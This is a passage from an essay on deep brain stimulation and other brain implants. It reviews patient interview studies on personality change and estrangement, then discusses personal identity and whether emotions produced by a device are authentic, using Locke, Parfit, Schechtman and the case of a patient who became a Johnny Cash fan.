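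People sometimes disliked a change but still thought it was theirs. Janet now spoke her mind, had lost friends over it, and cared less about other people's problems. She wasn't pleased about this, but she suspected that OCD had made her too accommodating and that this was what she was really like. Other changes felt foreign. One woman's sex drive rose so much that it seemed to belong to someone else, "as if there was someone standing next to me". After her therapist changed the settings, she said, "now it's me again". She was also the only person who felt less herself overall, because she had become short-tempered. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was new.

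De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose a varied group, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who had unusual experiences or described them well, so 13 out of 18 is not a success rate.

People with Parkinson's disease seem to feel unfamiliar to themselves more often than people with OCD do. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Schüpbach and colleagues in which 19 of 29 Parkinson's patients had this feeling after surgery. De Haan's group suggests that the two groups of patients want different things from the operation. Both became blunter and more irritable, but people with OCD have surgery to think and feel differently, whereas people with Parkinson's mainly want to move better. Losing some inhibition may be a relief to someone with OCD but a side effect for someone with Parkinson's.

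In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's one to six years after surgery. Eight said they felt estranged from themselves at least occasionally. In the worst case, a woman developed mania and attempted suicide. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said, and her children told her they didn't recognise her.

More often, patients felt so much better that they misjudged what they could do. One woman felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. She spent two months in a wheelchair and blamed the DBS. Gilbert and colleagues call this "restorative" estrangement, a term that describes how patients could regain their strength and still act in ways that surprised them.

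The researchers also found that patients who had felt alienated by their illness before surgery more often reported estrangement after it. Four patients had not seen Parkinson's as an intrusion on their lives, and none of them reported estrangement. Of the 13 who had seen it that way, eight reported estrangement and five gave accounts too unclear to classify. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the two feelings were unrelated, and the unclear accounts are counted as no estrangement, there would still be about a 1 in 19 chance that none of the four would report estrangement. The patients also described their lives before and after surgery in the same interview, and someone who is unhappy now may remember the past as worse than it was.

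### Feeling better and feeling like oneself

In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues avoided some of this problem by also interviewing people before surgery. They interviewed six patients with severe depression and five caregivers (four spouses and a parent), then interviewed them again 9 to 11 months after stimulation began, except for one patient who found a second interview too much of a burden.

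Before the operation, a man the researchers call Christopher worried that he might "come out the other side like Jekyll and Hyde". Afterwards he said he was the man he had been 20 years earlier. His wife mostly agreed, though she found him "just a little bit more self-centred", which she put down to his long illness. He was one of only two patients with a clear and lasting benefit. Three others improved slightly or briefly, and one of them described "little sparks of who I used to be". Patients who got no benefit felt much the same as before, apart from one who had felt unlike herself during manic episodes that the stimulation set off.

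So patients' sense of being themselves seems to rise and fall with how well the treatment works. Similarly, the only person in De Haan and colleagues' study who saw no change in himself was also the one who had benefited least. When a patient says that DBS restored her true self, it is therefore hard to tell whether she has discovered something about who she is or mostly means that she feels well.

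Feeling well also brought new problems. One husband had made all the decisions for about ten years because his wife was too depressed to make them, and now he had to stop. He said their relationship had become more complicated, although he was glad she was better.

### Is it sadness or a relapse?

People who recover from severe depression still have bad days, which can frighten them. Science News' *What’s it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?* describes Jon Nelson, who had surgery in August 2022 and felt so good that he saw no need for the psychological rehabilitation that came with it. About six weeks later his mood sank. He overate, slept too much and invented an excuse to miss an appointment at his children's school.

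Nelson knew that the researchers planned to switch off his stimulation around the sixth month. He emailed his psychiatrist to ask whether they had secretly done it early. The reply, "Your device is absolutely on," ruled that out but didn't settle whether he was just having a bad week or his depression was coming back despite the stimulation.

Shannon O'Neill, a psychologist who works with Nelson and other patients, says they often talk about how to tell depression from everyday sadness. After years of constant misery, people have had little practice with moods that pass. Another patient, Amanda, said that at first she felt as if she were "standing on the edge of a cliff" and might fall back into depression.

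These patients' sadness is a good reason to doubt that DBS makes people artificially cheerful. It also shows that people can have trouble telling grief from illness, which the detector in the UCSF implant couldn't do. A closed-loop device might make the difference harder to learn. If an implant cut short every low mood within minutes, its user would rarely find out that she could feel sad and recover without help. Nobody has tested this, and for someone with a history of suicide attempts, the device might still be worth using.

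### When relatives see a different person

Relatives report changes in personality more often than patients do. De Haan and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Lewis and colleagues of 27 people with Parkinson's, in which six patients thought they had changed, while ten caregivers thought the patient had. In another study from that year, Pham and colleagues assessed 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months after. Relatives said the patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients saw no difference.

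One worrying explanation is that stimulation makes some people worse at noticing their own behaviour. If so, their own reports of whether they have changed are less reliable.

But relatives aren't neutral observers either. Adrian's wife was glad that he suffered less, but she felt that "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when people found him annoying. The couple tried other settings, but his compulsions came straight back. She may well have been right about his manners, but she had presumably never known him without OCD, so she couldn't tell whether the stimulation had made him this way or he would always have been like this without the disorder.

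The way researchers ask also affects what they find. Lewis and colleagues first asked a yes-or-no question about whether the patient's personality had changed, and apparently asked for details only after a yes. Several of de Haan and colleagues' participants would have answered no, and the researchers would have missed some very large changes.

### Does the stimulation cause the changes?

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2021) that there was too little data to support or refute claims that DBS changes personality, according to Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues in *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains* (2023). Merner and colleagues share the worry that theory has run ahead of evidence. A later review by Shaw and colleagues suggests that this worry is fair. Of the 77 works it covered on the ethics of DBS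 and similar treatments, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and two contained original quantitative data.

In their 2017 paper, Gilbert and colleagues accused many philosophers of assuming that deep brain stimulation (DBS) caused a change because the change came after it. Such changes can have many other causes. Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality as it progresses, and so can the drugs for it. Gilbert and colleagues cite a finding that almost 17% of patients on dopamine agonists, one class of these drugs, develop problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping. Doctors also often reduce medication after surgery, which may leave some patients apathetic.

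*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) compares 17 Parkinson's patients with DBS and 15 without electrodes, who had pumps that deliver the drug levodopa. Patients and relatives in both groups reported that the patients had become less conscientious and more prone to negative feelings, though to varying extents. Some of this change therefore probably comes from the disease, the drugs or the passing of time. The groups were small, and patients who get a pump may differ from those who get an implant. But the result fits an earlier study of 11 patient–caregiver pairs, summarised in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, which found that personality changes were most marked when they accompanied the progress of the disease.

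Relief from symptoms can also change someone's life. A man who used to spend all day on rituals suddenly has time for friends and work, and he may become more confident because he can leave the house. De Haan and colleagues' patients usually had cognitive behavioural therapy as well, so even a dramatic improvement after surgery may not have been due to the electrodes alone.

Philosophers tend to discuss unusual cases, such as a patient who attempted suicide or one who fell in love with Johnny Cash's music, rather than patients who can hold a cup again and report little else. Interviews can be skewed too, because patients may want to please the people who treated them and so make DBS sound better than it is. Merner and colleagues reduced this risk by using interviewers from outside the clinics.

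Their study gives the critics some support. They interviewed 21 people in five trials of adaptive DBS, before treatment and about six months after surgery. Eight had Parkinson's, five had OCD, four had Tourette's syndrome, three had essential tremor and one had dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions. Seventeen described positive personality changes, such as being happier or more sociable. About half noticed no change in their sense of identity, and eight said they had returned, or were returning, to who they had been before the illness. Nobody regretted the operation. The person with dystonia said, "Every time I go and get reprogrammed, there's another new me," and seemed quite happy about it.

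Merner and colleagues also gave participants questionnaires, but the group was too small to yield useful statistics or rule out rare harms. They cite estimates that 1% to 15% of Parkinson's patients develop problems such as compulsive gambling after DBS in the subthalamic nucleus, and only nine of their participants had electrodes there. Even if the true rate were 15%, a group of nine would contain no cases almost a quarter of the time.

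The critics are right that studies are lacking, but that doesn't show that DBS leaves personality alone, and some changes closely follow changes in the stimulation. The woman with the unwanted sex drive felt like herself again once her therapist adjusted the settings. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge cases in which switching off the stimulation ended an episode of mania. Science News reports that when his batteries run down, a Dutch man with OCD, apparently Adrian, drifts back to his old music without noticing.

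If a change goes away when the current is switched off, the current was probably helping to cause it. The current could still be responsible for a change that stays, because stimulation may alter connections in the brain for a long time.

Another reply is that patients and families have to live with a change whatever caused it. They do, and that's a good reason to ask about personality at every check-up, but the right response still depends on the cause. A couple struggling to adjust to a recovery may need counselling, while a patient who has become reckless because of the stimulation needs different settings rather than advice to fit the recklessness into her life story.

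DBS seems to change some people's behaviour in ways that matter to them, but nobody knows how often. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) describes such changes after psychiatric DBS as uncommon, usually mild and temporary. Most of the interviews fit that description, but a few dozen patients are too few to establish how common the serious cases are.

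### A warning device that became part of its user

Most of Gilbert and colleagues' participants rarely noticed their implants and talked about them as part of their bodies. "I charged myself up this morning," one said. Others found their devices harder to ignore. One of Thomson and colleagues' patients spent two or three hours recharging every second night. In *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women* (2025), a woman with Parkinson's says she no longer wears sleeveless tops because the implant and scar show on her chest.

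A woman with epilepsy who took part in an Australian trial of an implant that predicted seizures came to regard the device as part of herself. Then the company behind it failed, and she had to have it removed. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* that she felt confused, disoriented and anxious afterwards. The researchers who studied her case asked whether removing such a device could violate a right to mental integrity.

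Vooijs and colleagues appear to be mistaken in saying that the implant also stimulated the brain to prevent seizures. Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, list the implant as "predictive & advisory", with electrodes on the surface of the brain. It warned users that a seizure was likely, and they decided what to do.

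Her case therefore shows that a device can become part of how someone sees herself without sending current into her brain. A reliable warning could change what she dares to do, such as going swimming or staying home alone with a baby. After a year or two of making decisions this way, she might reasonably feel that the device had helped make her who she was. The cause of her distress is less clear. She had lost something she felt was part of her, but she had also lost her warnings, and anyone would be anxious about having seizures without notice again. Only six people from the trial gave interviews, and Starke and colleagues' review indicates that some users of the device felt estranged instead.

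### What about implants that run on AI?

These interviews provide little evidence about AI-driven stimulation. Starke and colleagues reviewed 36 interview studies of people who use brain devices. Of these, 26 were about DBS and 19 about Parkinson's disease. Starke and colleagues describe the evidence on closed-loop devices with AI as "so far nascent" and cite only two studies. None of the studies with repeated interviews followed people for more than a year.

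Merner and colleagues' study is at most a partial exception. All 21 people had joined trials of adaptive stimulation, but some had not yet received it by the second interview, and the questions were about DBS in general. Most said they were not worried about automatic adjustments, but their answers are weaker evidence if they had never experienced them.

One participant with tremor noticed that just thinking about their hands would switch on the adaptive system's stimulation. The trial team had not expected this and was working on a fix. The case shows that a user can sometimes work out what a closed-loop device is responding to, though it probably helped that the trigger was simple and came up often. Someone whose implant responded to a pattern that accompanies loneliness might never make the connection.

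Open-loop patients can more easily trace changes in themselves to the device. One of Gilbert and colleagues' participants set off on foot to meet her husband, who was several days' walk away. She knew she wasn't herself and that her stimulation "had been turned up that day". She said that drugs creep up on you, but with DBS she knew what the cause was and that someone could fix it. She could blame the device because a clinician had changed it once, on a day she remembered. If software had been adjusting the current hundreds of times a day, she would have had no single change to identify as the cause.

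Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) worry about a more extreme case, in which AI models trained on large collections of brain recordings steer people's mental states before they are aware of it. Interviews alone are a poor way to detect this, since people can only describe what they notice. Relatives might notice more, but they would also struggle to identify the cause.

A better test would be to interview the UCSF trial's patients and their relatives twice, once while the implants run in a closed loop and once while they run on a timer, with nobody in the interviews knowing which mode is on. If patients felt less like themselves in one mode, illness, surgery and relief would be poor explanations, because they would be much the same in both.

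## Can changed feelings or memories make someone a different person?

When Adrian's wife said he was not the man she had married, she meant that he had changed, not that he had died in surgery and been replaced by someone else. A device can clearly make someone a different person in that sense. It is much harder for a device to do so in the numerical sense, in which one individual stops existing and another takes their place.

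Some philosophers think that a person survives as long as her body does. Others think she survives as long as enough of her brain does, a view Derek Parfit calls the Physical Criterion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On either view, a new mood or a lost memory makes no difference to who someone is, because the same living brain is still there. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have thought that survival depends on some kind of mental continuity. On that view, devices that change emotions or memories could matter more.

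### Locke's test and the forgetful general

John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that as far back as someone's consciousness extends, "so far reaches the identity of that person". On the usual reading, a woman today is the same person as the girl who stole a bicycle if she can remember stealing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that Locke connected identity with accountability. According to Parfit, Locke claimed that nobody can have committed a crime he doesn't now remember. If that were right, a device that erased a thief's memory of a robbery would make it true that he had never committed it. Parfit replies that people clearly forget things they have done, as he had forgotten putting on his shirt that morning.

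Thomas Reid gave the best-known objection in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag, and late in life he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That can't be right, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

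The usual answer is to require a chain of memories instead of a direct memory. A blog post, The Grice Club's *Shoemaker loves Grice* (2020), credits the philosopher Paul Grice with a prominent version. The general is the same person as the boy if a series of stages links them, each containing memories of an earlier one, even if the general doesn't remember being the boy. This makes identity much harder to damage with a memory device, because if someone erased the general's memory of the flag, he would still remember plenty of other things from his time as an officer.

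### Whose memory is it?

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, thought Locke's theory was circular. If Anna, the invented patient, seems to remember paying a fine in 1995, we can't call this a real memory until we know that she was the one who paid. Memory then can't explain what makes her the same person as the one who paid, because we have to know that she is that person first.

In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), Sydney Shoemaker avoided this problem with the idea of quasi-memory. In Parfit's version, someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends on that experience through the right kind of cause. An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory of one's own experience. Because the definition doesn't assume that the person who seems to remember the experience is the person who had it, a theory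 of identity can use it without being circular.

Shoemaker points out that a man who accurately remembers seeing John yesterday might really have seen John's twin, but he normally can't be wrong that he was the one who did the seeing. If people could quasi-remember each other's lives, he could be wrong about that too.

Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memories into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember lightning that Paul saw strike a bell tower in Venice, although she has never been to Italy. Jane should conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul. She has not become Paul, because she has far too few of his memories to be a continuation of him.

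No device can copy a memory like this, but the definition helps us think about implanted memories. Suppose Anna wakes up with a vivid memory of nearly drowning as a child. If a device copied it from a woman who nearly drowned, Anna has a quasi-memory and is wrong only about whose experience it was. If engineers invented the scene, nobody had the experience, so Anna doesn't have a quasi-memory.

It is also possible that Anna did nearly drown but forgot it, and that software built the scene from her mother's description. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a climber's companion shouts just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious. The companion later tells him what he shouted, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the conversation, so it isn't a real memory. Anna's wouldn't be one either, even if every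 detail were correct. She couldn't tell any of these cases apart by how they felt, so she would have to find out what the device had done.

A device might also combine real experiences into an event that never happened. The mice with the false fear had been in the first box and had felt a shock, but not in the same place. If a person remembered such a combination, each part could be a genuine memory, but nobody would have had the whole experience.

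Memory prostheses raise a different question, because the patients in those experiments did see the pictures they later remembered, and the device only helped them store what they saw. Parfit distinguishes theories that require a memory to have its normal cause from theories that accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He compares an unusual but reliable cause to an artificial eye. A blind woman with such an eye would have something just as good as sight, even if someone insisted that she wasn't really seeing. If a reliable implant let a man recognise his grandchildren, it would be similarly pedantic to tell him that he doesn't really remember them, though current implants are not reliable.

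Philosophers disagree about whether quasi-memory makes sense. Morgan argues that no one could have a memory-like relation to another person's past. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, replies that I can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it, and then ask separately whether it was me.

*Further thoughts on memory* describes and rejects a more specific objection from the philosopher Marya Schechtman. She holds that what a memory is about depends partly on the rest of the person's mind, so some of it will be lost in a transplant. If Paul went to Venice to end his marriage, Jane might get his memory of the lightning and the bell tower without the dread. The paper replies that a memory's content depends on the person's relations to the physical and social world, rather than on its place among their other thoughts.

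If Schechtman is right, ordinary mood devices could affect memory more widely than they seem to. A device that changed Anna's whole outlook might slightly change what all her old memories meant to her, without altering any of them directly.

### How many connections can someone lose?

A chain made only of memories has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody remembers anything during dreamless sleep, so if identity depended only on memory, Anna would not be the person asleep in her bed. But she keeps her beliefs while she sleeps, and Parfit therefore also counts other direct connections, such as carrying out an earlier intention or continuing to have the same belief, desire or character trait.

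He calls these connections psychological connectedness. It comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of connections between two days or only one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may have few direct connections to herself at ten, but each day of her life was strongly connected to the next, so she is continuous with that girl. On the psychological view, she is the same person as long as the continuity has the right kind of cause and nobody else is continuous with the girl in the same way.

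Parfit counts connectedness as strong if a person keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many connections as almost everybody does in real life. To see how much change this allows, suppose nearly everyone has at least 10,000 connections from one day to the next, so the threshold is 5,000. Anna has exactly 10,000: 4,000 memories of experiences, 3,500 beliefs, 1,500 desires and intentions, and 1,000 habits and traits. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to count such things.

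One night a device erases her memory of the quarrel with her brother, and 40 other connections go with it, including her belief that he is selfish and her intention to skip his wedding. She has lost about 0.4% of the total. Her implant then lifts her mood, which breaks another 300 connections by changing her desires, intentions and gloomy beliefs. She still has 9,659 connections, nearly twice as many as she needs.

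Even if she lost all 4,000 memories of her experiences, she would have 6,000 connections left. She would fall below the threshold only if she also lost something else on the same scale, such as all her desires and intentions, which would leave 4,500. On this theory, a change therefore threatens her identity only if it is both sudden and very broad, and the experiments on stimulation and sleep cues produced nothing close to that.

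It isn't clear what would follow if she did end up with 4,500. Parfit says that half is enough, but he doesn't say that slightly less is too little, and he doubts anyone could define a precise limit. He also thinks that in some cases there is no answer to whether the later person is the same. He compares this to a club that stops meeting. Years later, its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules don't cover this, we can know everything that happened and there would still be no answer to whether it is the same club.

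The theory has a stranger result for slow changes, which can leave Anna the same person but with almost nothing in common with the woman who had the operation. Suppose software replaces a random 2% of her connections with new ones every day. She keeps 9,800 from each day to the next, far more than the threshold, so by the theory's rule she remains the same person. But after a year only about six of the original 10,000 are left (10,000 × 0.98³⁶⁵).

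Parfit can explain why this should worry Anna. He argues that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, especially connectedness, rather than identity itself. Anna would still exist after the operation, but much of what she had cared about in staying alive would be lost. In an earlier paper, Parfit (1973) went further, arguing that personal identity itself has degrees because the continuity it depends on does. People also change a lot without devices, but usually over decades and with some say in it.

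Counting connections also treats them all as equally important, which Parfit doesn't seem to believe. He says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". In Anna's case, amnesia would break 4,000 connections, while a nastier character might break a few hundred. So although the count is a reasonable guide to whether she survives, it is a poor guide to how bad the change would be.

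Parfit also considers a stricter theory on which only normal causes preserve continuity. On that theory, "direct tampering with the brain" would break the continuity of someone's character if the changes were radical and unwanted, but growing older would not. Parfit rejects this theory, though it seems to fit brain implants well. I think it would be hard to accept as an account of numerical identity, because two people could end up with exactly the same new character and only one would have kept the continuity, just because an electrode caused the other's change.

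### Does her life story still hold together?

Narrative identity is easier to damage. Schechtman holds that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as stories. Goddard explains that for such a story to count, the person must be able to articulate why she acts and feels as she does, and the story must fit the basic facts that other people can observe.

A false memory can pass the first test and still fail the second. Suppose a chatbot leads Anna to believe, falsely, that her brother once hit her. She can easily explain why she avoids him, but her explanation is wrong. Small errors shouldn't count for much, since everybody's life story contains some. This error matters because she has built years of her life around it, and it would matter more if she refused to give it up when her whole family told her it hadn't happened.

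A changed mood can cause the opposite problem. Anna may have all her facts right and still be unable to say why she feels hopeful. Schechtman argues that patients whose values or behaviour change abruptly after DBS have trouble explaining their actions. If the device caused their new motives, they can't say their actions came from their own plans, and if they insist that the motives are their own, their story doesn't fit the facts.

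This seems too pessimistic. A patient can truthfully say that an implant relieved her depression and that she then went back to work because she had always liked her job. People often explain themselves by mentioning causes they didn't choose, such as a good night's sleep or a strict father. A closed-loop device makes a detailed explanation harder. Anna may know that her implant helps in general without knowing whether it contributed to her good mood on Tuesday, but few people can explain every good mood they have.

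Schechtman also thinks that patients can repair a broken life story. She discusses a woman who felt alienated by the stimulator implanted in her body. The woman made the device part of her story by creating an artwork from a chest X-ray that showed it.

Guevara and Muñoz (2026), in *Disembodied neurorights?*, quote Zawadzki and Adamczyk's worry that someone who removes or dampens a painful memory may lose the chance of a "redemption sequence", in which suffering leads to something good. For example, a man who survives a crash might become a paramedic because of it. If he forgot the crash, he would no longer know why he had chosen the job.

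The worry is stronger for erasing memories than for dampening the emotions attached to them. A man who remembers the crash without panicking can still become a paramedic, and might find it easier. Some people never find meaning in what happened to them, and it would be cruel to withhold treatment in case they eventually did.

### Is stigma a bigger threat than the electrode?

Françoise Baylis agrees that identity is narrative but thinks it is a mistake to call DBS a threat to it. In *I Am Who I Am* (2013), she argues that the claim is false, trivially true or misdirected. It is false because identities are always changing, so a change in the story is not in itself a threat. If any dramatic event in a life story counts as a threat, the claim is true but trivial, because it applies equally to a divorce or a new baby. It is misdirected because the real threat comes from discrimination against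 people with disabilities.

Her last point depends on her view that people create their identities together. According to Goddard, Baylis thinks that a person's story about themselves works only if others accept it enough for that person to live by it. Suppose a teacher with Parkinson's disease still thinks of himself as a good teacher, but his colleagues see only a sick man with an electrode in his brain and stop giving him classes. After a while he may start to see himself as they do, because of how they treat him rather than because of the electrode.

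Stigma probably does harm some patients in this way. But de Haan and colleagues rightly reply that this doesn't show that DBS has no effect of its own. Stigma and DBS could both change how someone sees herself. They add that DBS isn't just any life event, given how much the brain has to do with who we are. The woman whose unfamiliar sex drive went away when her therapist changed the settings is a good example of a direct effect, since nobody's attitude had to change first. Whether stigma does more damage overall is an empirical question that the interviews with patients don't settle.

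Baylis allows one exception. If stimulation makes someone gamble compulsively, his actions no longer flow from his own intentions and beliefs, which threatens his agency. In a severe case, he may lose the ability to help shape his own story, which puts his identity at risk too. De Haan and colleagues doubt that her theory can explain what has gone wrong in such cases, because it gives other people too little reason to question what someone says about himself. If a manic patient believed that he was a brilliant investor and his friends agreed, his story would have all the acceptance her theory requires. Their objection seems less fair to Schechtman, whom they also criticise, because her reality constraint gives his family a reason to challenge his story with evidence such as his bank statements.

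Goddard tries to improve on Baylis by distinguishing between having a life story and governing one's life. She draws on work by Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker to ask whether DBS helps or hinders the skills a person uses to understand herself, make decisions and act on them. A gambler might tell an accurate and coherent story about how his implant made him reckless and his wife left. He knows who he is, but he can't do what he thinks he should. Goddard thinks his identity is threatened only if he loses so many of these skills that he can no longer contribute to his own story. Other people can help him recover the skills or make it harder.

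This is more useful to a clinic than asking whether a patient's personality has changed, because a doctor can check whether the patient can reflect on a decision and stick to it. But it doesn't account for what Adrian's wife felt. She still believed she had lost the man she married, even though he seems to have been able to run his own life after surgery.

### What do people mean by "a different person"?

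Adrian's wife was talking about his character, and moral character may be especially important to judgments like hers. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols have studied how moral traits affect whether people judge someone to be the same person.

Imagine a study that describes two men with head injuries. One forgets his past, and the other becomes cruel. Suppose most people say that only the cruel man is now a different person. This might look like evidence that Locke was wrong and that identity depends on morality instead of memory.

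But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when we say someone has become a different person, we normally assume that she still exists and has changed in some important way. If so, the answers wouldn't be about numerical identity. The researchers could check by asking whether the cruel man still owes his mortgage, or whether his wife is now a widow. If people say he owes the money and she is still married, they think he is the same individual with a worse character.

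Some people might say that she really is a widow. That would show they believe the original man has gone, but they could be mistaken. A survey can show how people use the word "same" and what they think follows from it, but it can't show whether a man has stopped existing, just as it couldn't show whether he has a tumour.

Such judgments still matter a lot to patients. The children who told their mother that they didn't recognise her after DBS knew she was their mother, which is presumably why the change upset them. If families care more about kindness than memory, a device that makes someone slightly colder could do more harm at home than one that makes them forgetful. Doctors would then have a good reason to ask relatives whether the patient seems colder, whatever the right theory of numerical identity is.

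### Does identity depend on the body too?

Parfit's imaginary surgeons work only on the brain, but Guevara and Muñoz think debates about changing memories pay too little attention to the rest of the body. They cite research linking memory to gestures, smiling, exercise, breathing, adrenal hormones and gut bacteria. They also draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's idea of somatic markers, bodily changes that people have learned to associate with emotional experiences. A man once bitten by a dog might feel his stomach tighten when he sees one, and this can affect what he remembers and what he decides to do.

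Their main warning is that changing the brain alone could separate it from the body, if devices become able to change memories precisely and if remembering really involves reliving some of the original bodily experience. Someone might no longer remember the dog but still tense up whenever a dog came near. This is why they want legal rights over the mind to protect the whole person.

The claim that memory and identity depend on the body as well as the brain is stronger than the evidence supports. Exercise can improve memory by affecting the brain, just as coffee can help someone write a letter without being part of the letter. To show that memories are partly in the body, researchers would need to find something a person remembers that is missing from her brain. Losing the use of much of the body also doesn't seem to make someone a different person. The man with paralysed arms and legs who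 used a brain–computer interface could still say which movements felt like his own.

The warning about separation is more convincing, because something like it may already have happened. In the neurofeedback experiment on fear of animals, participants' bodies became calmer but their reported fear did not fall significantly. This is the reverse of the case of the man who forgets the dog but still tenses up, and it came from a treatment that trained only brain activity. The mismatch didn't make anyone a different person, but it would be confusing to fit into a life story.

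## Is an emotion produced by a device authentic?

Even if Anna is the same person after her operation and can tell a coherent story about her life, she may wonder whether a feeling that followed a burst of current is really hers. It is hers in the trivial sense that nobody else is having it. Someone who doubts that it is authentic might mean that it didn't come from her own character or history, that it doesn't fit what it is about, or that she wouldn't endorse it if she thought it over.

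Fear is a fitting response to a dog that is about to bite, but not to a stuffed dog. An emotion can be fitting without being useful. A climber might be safer if she felt no fear, but fear is still a fitting response to a long drop.

### Calm at a funeral

In the earlier example, Anna goes to her father's funeral with an implant that can't tell grief from depression. She loved him and has always cried easily, but the implant damps her grief, so she feels calm throughout the service and reads the eulogy without faltering. Dasgupta, Schönau and colleagues (2021), in *Does Closed-Loop DBS for Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders Raise Salient Authenticity Concerns?*, imagine a similar patient, who goes to a funeral and finds that he can't cry.

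Anna's calm doesn't come from her character or her years with her father, since both would have led her to cry. If she had been just as composed at her mother's funeral, before she had the implant, this calm would match her character, but it would still come from the implant.

Grief would fit Anna's situation, because she has lost someone she loved. It is harder to say how much grief would fit. Most people grieve less after a year, although their loss is just as great, and few people would call this a mistake. If the implant only reduced Anna's grief, so that she felt sad but could still speak, her emotion might still fit.

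Whether she endorses the calm depends on what she cares about. She may be grateful because she wanted to deliver the eulogy well, or she may be horrified a week later at how little she felt. If she is grateful, she endorses a calm that didn't come from her character or fit her loss.

Now suppose depression has left Anna numb and the implant lets her weep at the funeral. The current helps cause her tears, but they come from her love for her father, they fit her loss, and she is glad of them. They pass all three tests, so a device can help produce an emotion without making it inauthentic.

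David Wasserman and Matthew Liao reached a similar conclusion about drugs. According to *The Pharmacological Induction of Emotions* (2008), a blog post about their paper, they think a drug-induced emotion might well meet reasonable conditions for authenticity. The blogger replies that how someone brings the emotion about matters more, and that some inauthentic emotions are unobjectionable. That seems right about Anna's eulogy. She might agree that her calm wasn't authentic and still be glad of it, as someone might be glad of a sedative before a flight.

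An emotion may not have to fit the situation to be authentic. A man who is jealous of his wife for no reason may be showing what he is like, so his jealousy can be authentic even if it is mistaken. Still, an emotion that doesn't fit can be a sign that someone has lost touch with her own life, which seems to be partly why Anna's calm is troubling.

### The man who became a Johnny Cash fan

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a real patient who is harder to classify. Mr. B. is apparently the man de Haan and colleagues call Adrian. Within six months of starting stimulation in the nucleus accumbens, his score on a standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

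The patient had never been a great music lover, and his favourites had stayed the same for decades: the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About six months after surgery, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years. He paced the room as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film. His old tastes returned whenever his device's batteries ran down.

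Mantione and colleagues take this quick return as a sign that stimulating the nucleus accumbens directly caused the new taste. They also suggest that he may have liked Cash because the songs suited his new confidence. The battery failures don't settle which explanation is right, because losing the current could also have made him less confident. The difference matters for authenticity because, if his confidence led him to Cash, the new taste had some connection to the rest of his personality.

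The patient's love of Johnny Cash doesn't seem to come from his earlier character, since he had ignored this kind of music for most of his life. It fits its object well enough, because many people without electrodes also find Cash's music moving. He endorses it enthusiastically, at least while the stimulation is on.

Mr. B. had surgery for OCD and unexpectedly became a fan of country music. His new taste could be authentic, since Wasserman and Liao conclude that an authentic emotion can have an artificial cause. But he didn't set out to acquire it, whereas someone who takes a drug to feel joyful at her sister's wedding has chosen an emotion that she has reason to want.

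### Finding a self or making one

On the common essentialist view, each of us has a true self, and we become authentic by discovering it and living accordingly. Existentialists think there is no true self to discover, and that we become authentic by choosing who to be. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) think there is some truth in both views.

An essentialist could say that the device gave Mr. B. a taste that wasn't his. She could also say that he had always been a Cash fan and that OCD had hidden it. The return of his old favourites when the current stopped fits the first explanation. It also fits the second if his OCD came back too, as Adrian's did when his doctors tried other settings, because the illness could have been hiding his true taste again. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could find out which explanation is true.

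In *Modulating Agency*, Brown (2019) doubts that people have a single true self. They behave differently with their families and their old friends, and it is hard to say which version is the real one. This is a good objection to the idea of a fixed self with sharp boundaries, but essentialists don't have to accept that idea. Pugh and colleagues quote the philosopher Neil Levy's more modest view that people have talents and dispositions that suit them to some activities better than others, and that they can change profoundly but not easily.

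An existentialist can more easily accept Mr. B's new taste in music as authentic. He chose to buy the records and make Cash part of his life, even though he didn't choose to find "Ring of Fire" moving, and nobody chooses their taste in music. If endorsing something on reflection is enough to make it authentic, his new taste seems authentic.

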